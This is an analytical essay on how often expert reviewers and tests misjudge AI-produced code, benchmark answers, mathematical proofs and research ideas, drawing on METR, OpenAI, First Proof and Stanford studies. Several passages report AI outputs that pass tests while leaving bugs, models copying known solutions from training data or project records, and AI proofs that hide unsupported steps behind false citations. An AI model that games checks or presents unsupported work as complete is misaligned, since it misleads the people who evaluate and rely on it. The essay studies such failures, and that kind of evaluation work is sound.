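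Maintainers rejected patches mainly for three reasons: poor code quality (verbosity or ignoring the project's conventions), breaking other code, and failing to fix the reported problem. Tests do not measure style, so a maintainer who rejects a working patch for its style does not contradict them. But if a maintainer finds that the bug is still there, the two do disagree, and anyone can settle the dispute by finding an input that triggers the bug. The Decoder quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors of this kind. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than its predecessor but also drew more complaints that the bug remained, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved on style.

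### Known-good controls that failed a second review

As known-good controls, METR used 47 of the human patches that had originally resolved these problems, chosen at random from about twice as many. A maintainer had once merged each one into the project's official code, and all of them pass the benchmark's tests. The four reviewers knew that people had written some of the patches, but they didn't know which ones or that maintainers had already merged them. They accepted 32 of the 47 (68%).

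The panel rejected about a third of the patches that its own projects had once judged good. Without these controls, a reader would have blamed the AI for every rejection. There were only 47 control patches, so the acceptance rate is uncertain, with a 95% Wilson interval of 54% to 80%. The four reviewers averaged about a dozen of these patches each, too few to tell a strict reviewer from a lenient one. Sphinx and pytest had only one reviewer each, so the study cannot show whether pytest's larger adjusted gap (43 points, compared with 23 for Sphinx and 18 for scikit-learn) reflects the project's higher standards or its reviewer's.

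Some of the 15 rejections may also have been right. The reference label is an earlier maintainer's decision, so the 68% measures agreement between two maintainers at different times. If some of the original merges were unwise, the real rate of false rejections is below 32%. The reviewers' other answers suggest that many of these cases were close. They also rated how near each patch was to something they would merge, and the human patches averaged about 90%. Around 85% of them scored 80% or more.

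METR used this score to check its main result. It counted a patch as a success if the patch passed the tests and scored above 80% for progress, which should remove most disagreements over minor details. The models' adjusted scores were still roughly half their test scores, so strictness about minor details does not explain the gap.

The reviews differed from real ones in several ways. Projects normally use continuous integration, which automatically runs tests and style checks on every proposed change. METR could not provide this because it had to restore old versions of the code. Instead, it told the reviewers that the patches had passed a grader built from tests, which may have made them less watchful for bugs. It also asked them to ignore the usual requirement that a patch include its own tests, which favoured the AI. Because the problems were old, a reviewer might have recognised a patch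 that was already part of the project. The agents had only one attempt, while human contributors usually revise their work after comments. METR therefore does not claim that the models are incapable of writing code that maintainers would merge.

### What dividing by 68% assumes

METR corrects for the maintainers' strictness by dividing their acceptance rate by the human baseline of 68%. If they accept 40 of 100 passing AI patches, the adjusted figure is 40 / 0.68, or about 59, which METR presents as a percentage of that baseline. Reading it as 59 good patches assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good AI patches at the same rate as good human ones, and that they never accept a bad patch.

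Let m be the share of patches that the maintainers accept, r their false rejection rate and a their false acceptance rate. The accepted patches are the good ones they did not wrongly reject plus the bad ones they let through, so

share of good patches = (m − a) / (1 − r − a).

METR's correction is this formula with r = 0.32 and a = 0. The table below shows the results for other values, with m = 0.40 throughout. The last column converts each result into a gap on the benchmark, where about 58% of attempts passed the tests.

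| Good AI patches wrongly rejected | Bad AI patches wrongly accepted | Good patches per 100 that passed | Gap between tests and corrected verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% (METR's correction) | 0% | 59 | 24 points |
| 45% | 0% | 73 | 16 points |
| 20% | 0% | 50 | 29 points |
| 32% | 10% | 52 | 28 points |
| 60% | 0% | 100 | none |

There are reasons to expect that reviewers wrongly rejected AI patches more often than human ones. The human patches had already been reviewed, and their authors had often improved them in response to comments. An AI patch that is only just good enough is more likely to be rejected because of a reviewer's mood or taste. Reviewers may also have recognised some of the human patches and accepted them with little scrutiny. Either effect would make METR's correction too small and the real gap narrower than 24 points. False acceptances would have the opposite effect,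 and reviewers who had heard that every patch passed its tests probably made some.

Even if both assumptions hold, the small number of controls leaves a wide range of possible gaps. The gap would be about 15 points if maintainers accept 54% of good human patches, and about 29 if they accept 80%. METR acknowledges that its published standard error of 2.7 points doesn't include this uncertainty. For the gap to vanish, maintainers would have to reject 60% of good AI patches, almost twice the rate for human ones. That seems unlikely, given that some of the rejections were for bugs. The tests do overstate how much of this code a maintainer would want, but the study gives only a rough estimate of how much.

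### Patches that had failed the tests

METR's study reveals little about false acceptance because very few of its patches failed the tests. The counts for the five models add up to 265 passing patches out of 296, so 31 failed. Some of the 265 were surely wrong as well, but an auditor would need a verdict from a source other than the tests and the maintainers to find out how many of those the maintainers accepted.

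The 31 failing patches covered 27 problems, and a maintainer accepted a failing patch on only one of those problems. METR attributes this to an error in the tests, which would mean the tests rejected valid work on 3.7% of the problems. It is equally possible that the patch was faulty and the maintainer missed the fault. In that case, the maintainers' false acceptance rate, counted by problem, is 3.7%, with a Wilson interval from 0.7% to 18%.

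On either reading, the maintainers accepted far less failing code than the students in the study by Wen and colleagues, who wrote a few tests of their own in ten minutes and accepted 30% to 48% of wrong programs. The maintainers knew their projects well and were deciding whether they would want to maintain the code. They also set a high standard, which reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections, including the 15 human patches they rejected. But the 31 patches came from a pilot and a later check, not from a random sample, so the comparison is weak evidence.

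METR's main analysis treats every patch that failed the tests as one a maintainer would also have rejected. Whether that is reasonable depends on how often the tests are wrong.

### Tests that fail correct programs

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, once estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified were flawed. It based this estimate partly on the fact that maintainers had merged the fix for every problem. But a good fix does not guarantee fair tests, because programmers often write tests for their own solution rather than for every solution that would work.

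OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team checked every flaw they reported. At least 59.4% of the problems had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. That percentage does not apply to the whole set, because the audit covered only problems that o3 struggled with. But even if all the other problems are sound, about 82 of the 500, or 16%, are faulty.

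In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that weren't in the description. In one case, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a program that does the same job under another name fails before any test runs. An expert who accepted that program would be right, but an audit that relied on the tests would record a false acceptance. In another 18.8%, the tests covered more than the task required. For example, one description reports a single bug in a mathematical function, while the tests come from a patch that fixed three. Another 5.1% had other faults.

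Experts had already screened these problems for such faults when OpenAI put the benchmark together in 2024. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, and OpenAI kept 500. If the later audit is right, at least 16% of those 500 were faulty. The faults were probably much harder to see in 2024, because the engineers did not have 64 failed attempts by a capable model to point them to a suspicious test.

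A passing test can also mislead. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible, but its written reasoning on one of them mentioned the release notes in which the required parameter appeared. The published solution was in the model's training data, so its pass is weak evidence that it could have solved the problem without that exposure.

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro. It withdrew that advice in July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. Investigator agents then examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and by their verdicts 249 were broken.

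The engineers and the agents differed most over tests that check too little, so that an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers named this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. The audit of SWE-bench Verified was unlikely to find such cases because it examined tasks that models kept failing, and models don't keep failing tests that are too easy. Neither count for SWE-bench Pro is exact. Some faults may remain among the 445 unflagged tasks, which nobody examined as closely. The engineers may also have found too many faults, because OpenAI doesn't mention mixing in sound tasks as controls, and people who see only suspect tasks may find fault too often. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions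 from the projects' records of past changes.

### Stricter tests and corrected answer keys

A natural response to lax tests is to add stricter ones. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, examined the effect of doing this for systems that turn questions into database queries. The usual check runs the system's query and a reference query on one database and compares the results. Two different queries can return the same table by chance, so a stricter check runs both on several databases designed to reveal differences between them. Two experts in SQL, the query language, judged the answers of two models without knowing the results of either check.

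Of the answers that the stricter check accepted, the experts called 17.7% wrong for one model and 15.1% for the other. Of the answers it rejected, they called only 36.8% and 36.3% wrong. An auditor who treated the stricter check as correct might therefore put the experts' false acceptance rate above 60%. Many of the disagreements seem to have come from ambiguous questions or faulty reference queries. To test whether reference queries were faulty, Liu and colleagues gave the experts questions whose reference query an AI reviewer had flagged as defective, along with unflagged questions as controls. The experts found defects in 54.8% of the flagged questions and 20.0% of the controls. From this the researchers estimate that 17.5% of all 508 questions have a faulty reference.

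Answer keys written by specialists fail in similar ways. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions, written mostly by professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to submit a question, and that only the roughly 13,000 that several leading models were marked wrong on went to expert review. A question with a wrong key passes this filter almost automatically, because a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong. If just 5% of the attempts had wrong keys and all of them got through, they would make up 27% of the 13,000. Reviewers then had to catch these errors, but according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology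 answers are wrong*, they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full.

FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI agents for scientific literature, used one of its agents and independent specialists to check the answers to the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation.

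In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole exam. They confirmed 668 questions, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many of the revisions changed only the explanation. On the text-only items where they changed the question or the answer, models' accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points, with GPT-5.2 going from 14% to 52%. However, the revisers consulted leading models' answers while deciding what was correct. If they leaned towards those answers, the models' scores would rise even where the old key was right. Some corrections are also debatable. One question asked how often a language model accepts text drafted by an identical copy of itself. The old answer was slightly less than always, because the hardware rounds numbers differently in the two computations. The new answer is always, which is correct in theory, but the question's writer evidently had real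 hardware in mind.

### How 10% of wrong labels changes the result

In the invented audit from the opening section, the experts accepted 24 of 80 wrong outputs (30%) and rejected 12 of 120 right ones. Suppose 20 of the 200 reference labels are wrong.

If the errors fall at random, about 8 wrong outputs are labeled "right" and 12 right outputs are labeled "wrong". The auditor then counts 84 outputs as wrong, of which 72 really are wrong and 12 are right. The experts accepted about 22 of the 72 and about 11 of the 12. The measured rate is therefore 39%, and the excess over the true rate comes entirely from good work that the experts were right to accept.

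The errors could instead all be on wrong outputs that the experts also accepted. This can happen if the tests and the experts both check only ordinary inputs. The auditor then counts 60 wrong outputs, 4 of which the experts accepted.

| Reference labels | Outputs labelled wrong | Accepted by the experts | Measured false acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 80 | 24 | 30% |
| 20 errors at random | 84 | 32 | 39% |
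| 20 errors on faults the experts also missed | 60 | 4 | 7% |

For random errors at a rate e, with w for the share of outputs that are wrong, the measured rate is

[(1 − e)wa + e(1 − w)(1 − r)] / [(1 − e)w + e(1 − w)].

The distortion grows as the work gets better, because more right outputs can be mislabeled as wrong and fewer outputs are actually wrong. If only 20 of the 200 outputs were wrong, the same experts and the same 10% of label errors would give a measured rate of 60%. Audits of strong models therefore need cleaner labels than audits of weak ones. The distortion is largest for careful experts. With 80 wrong outputs, a panel that never made a mistake would still appear to accept 14% of them.

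### Blind adjudication of disagreements

Disputed outputs usually go to an adjudicator, another qualified person who decides which verdict was right. The adjudicator should see the work and the arguments but not which verdict came from the test and which from the expert, because people may defer to a test that looks objective or to a colleague with a reputation. OpenAI's procedure for SWE-bench Pro provided part of this protection. The engineers formed their own judgement from the task, its tests and the reference solution before they saw the automatic analysis, and they passed disagreements on for further review. Liu and colleagues kept their two experts blind to both checks throughout. In the revision of Humanity's Last Exam, two expert teams proposed repairs independently, but the people who made the final decision could see the models' attempts.

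In the example with random errors, a perfect adjudicator who settled every dispute between the labels and the experts would lower the measured rate from 39% to about 27%. This is slightly below the true 30% because the labels and the experts both accepted a few wrong outputs, which were therefore never disputed. In the example with a shared blind spot, adjudicating disputes leaves the measured rate at 7%, because all 20 label errors are on outputs that both accepted. To find such errors, the auditor has to mix a random sample of agreed outputs in with the disputed ones, without telling the adjudicator which are which. In this example the labels and the experts both accept 128 outputs, of which 20 are wrong, so a sample of 40 would contain about six wrong ones. The agreed outputs also act as controls on the adjudicator, who would otherwise know that every item was in dispute.

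Adjudicators are experts too, and METR's controls show how often one competent maintainer overrules another. Their decisions carry more weight when they come with evidence that other people can check, such as an input that makes the program fail or a published measurement that contradicts the answer key. Even with a proof checker, a person may need to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. A complaint about style may have no such evidence behind it, and then an adjudicator can only add a third opinion. It is better to let adjudicators mark such cases as undecided, as Zhai and colleagues did with 689 of their 2,500 questions. The auditor should then calculate the false acceptance rate twice, counting every undecided output first as wrong and then as right, because the graders' mistakes may be concentrated in those cases.

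## Mathematicians refereeing AI proofs, and what later checking found

In 2026, mathematicians began to referee AI-written proofs in an organised way, each in their own specialty. They are more expert than the graders in the earlier cases, and a proof is either complete or it isn't, so taste should matter less. Their verdicts can still be wrong, which usually emerges later, when another reader finds a gap, a new theorem confirms or contradicts the result, or a proof checker such as Lean accepts a formal version.

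Much of this refereeing took place in First Proof, a project in which mathematicians give AI systems research problems that they have solved but not published. It held three rounds between February and October 2026.

### A proof that lost its experts' support within six days

On 5 February, 11 mathematicians released ten lemmas, minor theorems used to prove a larger result, and gave the public a week to prove them. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reports that the organisers had tested AI models on the lemmas. The models produced a confident proof of every lemma, but only two of the ten proofs were correct.

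OpenAI posted its attempts on 14 February. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that, based on expert feedback, six of the ten (problems 2, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) had "a high chance of being correct". Other mathematicians had already pointed to possible holes in at least one of the six. By 20 February, the date of its own account, OpenAI had changed its mind about one proof. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, attribute the change to criticism from experts and the wider community, but do not describe the flaw.

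That proof was apparently the one for problem 2. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* gives two lists from OpenAI, one with the six problems above and the same list without problem 2. The article presents the shorter list as earlier, but the other dates suggest it came later. The experts' favourable verdict therefore stood publicly for at most six days.

The experts who vouched for the proofs may also have helped to shape them, since OpenAI's models worked with "expert feedback" during the week. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* also reports that for some problems the company presented the best of a few attempts, chosen by human judgement. Choosing attempts this way favours errors that people miss, much as training against a grader favours errors the grader misses, though the effect is far weaker.

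If the other five proofs the experts favoured are correct, one of the six they favoured was wrong. The false acceptance rate also depends on how many of the remaining four attempts were wrong. If all four were, the experts favoured one of the five wrong proofs. The 95% Wilson interval for that rate is wide, from 4% to 62%, because there are so few proofs.

The organisers could hardly vet some of the first-round solutions, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. They also couldn't always tell how much of a solution was the AI's own work. For the second round, they ran the AI systems themselves and recruited referees.

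### Thirty referees and 39 proofs

Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe that round, which ended in June, in *First Proof Second Batch*. They chose ten new problems, each with an unpublished human proof of at most eight pages that another specialist had checked. They tested OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses built by academic teams. A harness is a program that calls public models many times. A technical fault stopped one harness from producing anything for one problem, which left 39 solutions.

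The people who wrote the problems suggested referees with expertise in the field, and the organisers confirmed three for each problem. The editors replaced the systems' names with animal names and sent each solution to two or three referees, or more if it looked intricate. The referees met at Harvard for two days. On average, each referee would have had about three or four solutions to read.

Referees could call a solution essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. The editors told them to imagine a competent mathematician fixing any error, and to call the revision minor if they would trust the repair without reading it. The top two grades counted as a pass. A correct proof had to get at least "minor revisions", however badly it was written or referenced, so referees could not fail it on style, whereas METR's maintainers could reject a working patch for its style.

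The editors passed 17 solutions, rating five essentially flawless and 12 in need of minor revisions. They asked for major revisions to three and rejected 19. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. One system's solution to a problem about random partial differential equations took a different approach from the human proof and impressed the referees.

According to the editors' summaries, the referees who gave a recommendation all agreed on 22 solutions and disagreed on two. The summaries of the other 15 do not make the individual grades clear. The referees therefore disagreed on 8% of the solutions with clear summaries, and on somewhere between 5% and 44% of all 39.

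In both reported disagreements, the referees still agreed on whether the solution should pass. In the first, one referee called the solution flawless and the other wanted minor changes to the wording. In the second, the solution cited two papers for a key fact, but one proved only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the fact was probably true and spent a long time looking for a proof. They agreed that the solution had a gap but debated whether it called for rejection or major revisions.

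Referees sometimes noticed different things, though the summaries describe no case in which one referee passed a proof and another found a fatal error in it. On a problem about von Neumann algebras (a kind of infinite-dimensional algebra), one referee named specific gaps in a solution. Another thought the approach was correct but estimated that an expert would need between two days and a week to fix the write-up. A lone objection can also be mistaken. One referee questioned a step in a proof about Möbius bands that turned out to follow directly from a textbook formula.

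This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the referees were in the same place and could ask each other mathematical questions. The editors did tell them to make their own judgements.

The referees had help, because the organisers already held a checked proof of each problem. One harness produced attempted proofs of the wrong answer to two of the problems, and the referees could reject both without finding the faulty step. When an AI system claims to have settled an open question, referees have no known answer or checked proof to compare with its work.

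### Detailed on the easy steps, thin on the hard ones

The referees repeatedly noticed that AI solutions worked through the routine parts of an argument in great detail but treated the hardest part superficially. There, a solution might appeal to "standard arguments" or cite a paper that did not contain the result. Five solutions by ChatGPT 5.5 Pro fit this pattern.

| Field of the problem | Step that needed a proof | What the solution offered instead |
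|---|---|---|
| Metric geometry | The main theorem | An equivalent theorem "quoted" from a paper that does not contain it |
| Random differential equations | That a property holds everywhere | A citation of a result that gives it only almost everywhere |
| Matroids | That the construction works | One vague paragraph with irrelevant citations |
| Von Neumann algebras | The main technical result | A citation, with no explanation of how it applies |
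| Discrete probability | Two key lemmas | Citations of sources that do not contain them |

None of the five passed. In the second example, "almost everywhere" allows exceptions on a set of zero size, and the difficulty of the problem was to rule those exceptions out. This was called the "key point" in the solution itself. The editors remark that a non-expert would struggle to isolate the error. In the last example, even a slightly weaker version of one of the two lemmas would imply a conjecture that nobody has proved.

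This pattern makes errors harder to find by spot checks. If one step of a 50-step proof is unsupported, a referee who checks ten steps at random has a 20% chance of checking the bad one. Otherwise, the referee sees ten correct, carefully explained steps. A specialist who knows where the difficulty lies can check that part first. Readers may also take thorough routine work as a sign of a careful author, which is a reasonable guess about a human colleague but a poor one about these systems.

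A false citation also hides a gap from anyone reading only the proof. To find it, a referee must open the cited paper and compare its theorem, condition by condition, with the version in the proof. Many solutions had faulty references even though the harnesses tried to check them. Length and poor organisation make checking harder too. One referee found a solution technically flawless but complained that its arguments were so interleaved that it was "quite difficult to check line-by-line".

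### Scores below zero in the third round

For the third round, 30 reviewers met at Carnegie Mellon University in October to grade five systems on ten more problems. They scored correctness, exposition and the attribution of earlier work separately, without knowing which system had written each solution (First Proof, *Third Batch Benchmark*, 2026).

*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, and that a solution counted as correct if its average score was at least 0.5. First Proof (2026) explains that the negative scores were meant to encourage systems to give no answer rather than a wrong one. If a blank scores zero and an answer scores either 1 or −1, a system gains on average from answering only when it is more likely to be right than wrong.

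| System | Main AI model behind it | Problems correct, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Some system solved each of the ten problems. Citations had improved, but reviewers found them adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions.

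The scoring rule gives some protection against errors that most referees miss. If two referees give a proof 1 and a third finds a fatal error and gives −1, the average is 0.33 and the proof fails. But if the third referee is less sure and gives −0.5, the average is 0.5 and the proof passes. GPT-6 Astra's solution to a geometry problem counts as correct in the total even though it scored 0.67, which means at least one referee withheld part of the marks.

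Jiang and colleagues also ran their own system, Ansatz, on these problems. Its AI verifier accepted solutions to nine of the ten, but no expert has graded those solutions. An experiment on the second-round problems suggests caution about such verdicts. When the AI agents that proposed intermediate claims also reviewed them, they rejected only 3 of 831. A separate AI verifier then re-examined 206 of the accepted claims and rejected 20, after which one problem no longer counted as solved. All the reviewers were AI systems, so these figures don't measure how often mathematicians miss errors.

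### What Lean accepts

A proof checker such as Lean could give a more independent verdict. A mathematician or a model writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in Lean's formal language. Short programs called tactics can fill in many of the steps. Users don't have to trust the tactics, because Lean turns the result into a complete proof and passes it to a small core program, the kernel, which checks every inference. If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results that the file relies on.

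People still have to read the formal statement and decide whether it means the same thing as the original theorem. For example, nobody has proved Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, but there are at least three ways to get a "proof" of it that Lean will process.

- The statement may be a mistranslation. If someone writes "some even number" in place of "every even number", the proof is 4 = 2 + 2.
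- The statement may be true only trivially. If someone adds the condition that the number is also less than 2, no number qualifies, and any conclusion about such numbers is true.
- The proof may contain a placeholder. Lean users write the word `sorry` where a proof is missing, and Lean then processes the rest of the file with a warning.

Placeholders are easy to find because a program can search for them and list every axiom that a proof uses. Mistranslations are harder to find. In *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of AI and formal mathematics, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) warn that a translation can compile and have a valid proof but change the original meaning. Ansatz's companion platform therefore compares the formal statement with the intended problem before anyone proves it. It checks for changed domains, added assumptions, omitted cases and weakened conclusions, then locks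 the statement so that later edits can't alter it. The comparison covers only the main theorem, not every supporting lemma. A definition can also be wrong while the theorem that uses it looks right, so a reader has to check the definitions too.

Even when the formal statement is faithful to the original, a proof that passes Lean does not show that a referee judged the written proof correctly. The formal proof may fill a gap in the written one or take a different route. An auditor who used Lean's result as the reference label would then mark a referee as correct for accepting a written proof whose gap the referee had missed.

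A failed attempt to formalise a proof does not show that the proof is wrong, because the person or model formalising it may have lacked the skill or the necessary library. Lean can show that a theorem is false if someone proves its negation, and it can verify a counterexample to a particular lemma. Otherwise, it is much better at confirming correct proofs than at identifying wrong ones. This is a problem for auditors, who need proofs known to be wrong to measure how often graders accept them.

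### Reviewing ten proofs that Lean had already accepted

In August 2026, OpenAI released ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science. According to OpenAI, an internal model found the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with its help, and the model then formalised the results in Lean. The published files list no placeholders in the main formal results. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that none of the ten had been peer reviewed.

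Outside reviewers therefore read these manuscripts after Lean had accepted the formal versions, which makes their reviews a poor test of what human reviewers miss. If all ten theorems are correct and the manuscripts are sound, there are no errors to miss, and the reviews can reveal only false objections.

Sienicki and Sienicki examined 18 reports on the ten results, with at least one on each, and found no surviving confirmed error in a main result. The reports vary in depth, and one on the first result recalculated a central constant but did not rederive all the estimates behind the argument. The 18 reports did not come from 18 independent reviewers, and the archive doesn't always record how much of a report an AI wrote. The audit is not an outside check, because Sienicki and Sienicki helped to run the project, contributed reviews to it and used AI to prepare their article.

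One objection was false. In an early review of the sixth result, on games played repeatedly with quantum resources, the reviewers objected that a condition in a lemma was reversed. The condition concerned the average probability of failure, which the manuscript marks with a bar over a letter. Software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar, which changed failure to success. The objection was plausible for the altered formula, and the reviewers withdrew it once they looked at the typeset page. A person or program can therefore reason well about a proof and still misjudge it if the text they read has been altered.

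The two reviewers of the eighth result, which bounds the volume of certain convex shapes, disagreed in a different way. One asked for minor revisions. The other offered no counterexample but asked for major revisions because several analytic steps were too compressed to check. Both recommendations are compatible with a correct theorem. The stricter reviewer was judging whether a reader could verify the argument from the text, and Lean's acceptance of a formal version does not establish that. Sienicki and Sienicki classify the case as "verification incomplete" and refuse to average the two recommendations.

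Later research provides another kind of check. The seventh result is about finding the point in a regular grid closest to a given target. OpenAI's theorem states that it is hard to compute even an approximate answer to within a factor of n^(1/400) of the best one, where n is the number of dimensions. A later preprint by another researcher raises this factor to almost n^(1/8). If the preprint is correct and uses the same definitions and assumptions, OpenAI's weaker conclusion follows from it, even if OpenAI's own proof has gaps.

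Support for the fourth result is less complete. Another preprint independently contradicts the same conjecture about infinite groups, with help from an AI model, but it gives only one pair of examples, while OpenAI claims an infinite family. An auditor can use these results to check whether a conclusion is true, but they are only indirect evidence of whether a referee was right to accept the proof.

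People can also mistake a correct proof for a new one. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, said that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the database of these problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". The model had found existing papers with solutions that Bloom did not know about. A proof checker can't detect this error, because it does not compare a theorem with the literature.

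In October 2026, OpenAI published a much larger set of 722 manuscripts from one of its internal models. Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI* reports that OpenAI has since withdrawn three, all from the group without Lean proofs. The withdrawals fit the expectation that unformalised proofs are more likely to contain errors, but we can't calculate an error rate from them because nobody knows how many of the other unformalised manuscripts are wrong.

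### What a false acceptance rate would need

These cases document individual mistakes. Estimating a false acceptance rate for expert referees requires a collection of proofs that specialists have judged and whose correctness was later settled by other means, with enough wrong proofs among them. None of the collections above qualifies, though a suitable one may exist elsewhere.

The second round of First Proof comes close to measuring how often referees accept wrong proofs. It has blind verdicts from specialists, but no independent check of the 17 solutions that passed. Of the 22 that did not pass, at least five were openly incomplete and so unlikely to fool anyone, which leaves 17 wrong or unfinished solutions that the referees caught. If later checking found a fatal error in one of the passing solutions, the panels' false acceptance rate would be 1 in 18, or about 6%, and if it found three,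 the rate would be 15%. Even if it found none, the 95% Wilson interval would extend to 18%. These rates would be for panels of two or three referees, and a single referee would probably miss more.

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) turns part of that round into a test for AI verifiers, with 16 solutions and the 24 errors that experts marked in them. The test treats the referees' reports as the truth, so if an AI verifier found a real error that the referees had missed, it would count as a false alarm. Specialists could re-examine the false alarms to look for missed errors, which would take far less work than formalising every proof.

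The same team also collected 100 mathematics papers with 109 errors that their authors later corrected. The corrections establish that the papers were wrong, which a Lean check rarely does, but the collection does not include verdicts from referees who read the papers before they were corrected. An auditor could mix the uncorrected versions with sound papers and give them to specialists who have not seen them. The result might still understate how much referees miss, since the collection contains only errors that somebody eventually found.

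Such a study would have to be fairly large. With 80 wrong proofs and an observed false acceptance rate of 5%, the interval would run from 2% to 12%. Adding 80 sound proofs as controls would bring the total to 160, about four times as many proofs as the 30 referees read in the second round. Formalising the proofs to settle whether they are correct would take more work, although OpenAI's releases suggest that models are reducing that work, at least for correct proofs.

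## Reviewers' scores for research ideas before and after the experiments were run

Nobody knows whether a proposed research method works until someone tries it. Experts still have to judge ideas in advance when they award grants or choose projects, and some now judge ideas written by language models. Three researchers at Stanford collected such judgements in 2024, had other people run the experiments, and compared the scores given before and after.

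### How reviewers scored the ideas on paper

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto asked 49 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, to write one proposal each within ten days. Most of the researchers were doctoral students. Every proposal had to be about prompting, or finding better ways to word requests to a language model. A program built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 4,000 ideas on each of seven topics, but only about 200 per topic were distinct. The program ranked the ideas by comparing them in pairs.

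A language model then rewrote all the proposals in one style. In a small check, experts could tell the AI's proposals from human ones only half the time, no better than guessing. The reviewers were 79 researchers, nearly all of whom had reviewed for major conferences or journals. Two to four reviewers scored each proposal from 1 to 10, each spending about half an hour on it.

The reviewers rated 49 human ideas, the program's 49 top-ranked ideas and 49 that Si picked by hand from its output. On novelty, the two AI groups scored 5.62 and 5.78, significantly higher than the human ideas at 4.86. On expected effectiveness, a forecast of how well the method would work, they scored 5.48 and 5.57 against 5.10, a difference that could be due to chance. The reviewers often disagreed. When the researchers split them in half and checked whether both halves put the same ideas at the top and bottom, the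 halves matched 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### The scores after 100 hours of work

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ideas. Each researcher named some preferred topics and received a random idea from them, without learning its source. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They worked for 103 hours on average, and each wrote a short paper. Another panel of 58 reviewers, who also did not know the ideas' sources, then scored the papers and code. Each project received about four reviews.

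| Score out of 10 | Human ideas, before and after | AI ideas, before and after | Extra fall for AI ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 | 1.04 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 | 1.84 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 | 1.83 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 | 1.35 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures, with p-values from 0.001 to 0.025. After the experiments, the AI ideas scored lower than the human ideas on all four, but none of those final differences is significant when each idea counts once. If each of the 181 reviews counts separately, the human ideas score significantly higher on everything except novelty, but reviews of the same project are not independent.

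The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores, though the final difference between the two groups wasn't significant. The difference in falls is clearer mainly because it includes the AI ideas' early lead. On effectiveness, the AI ideas began 1.17 points ahead and finished 0.66 behind, so they fell 1.83 points more. Si and colleagues say that comparing each idea with itself also removes the variation in quality between ideas, but it can't have removed much, because an idea's early and late scores were almost unrelated. It therefore matters a great deal whether the early lead was real.

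The human ideas' average score for effectiveness stayed about the same, but it was low. On the later form, 3 meant that a method was mostly on a par with existing ones, and 5 meant mixed results. Both groups of ideas averaged below 5.

### The weak link between early and late scores

If reviewers could pick out promising ideas, the ideas they scored highly before the experiments should have scored better afterwards. For effectiveness, the correlation between early and late scores was 0.17 among AI ideas and 0.02 among human ideas, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. For excitement, it was 0.21 among human ideas and −0.32 among AI ideas, so the AI ideas that had most excited reviewers tended to score slightly lower after the experiments.

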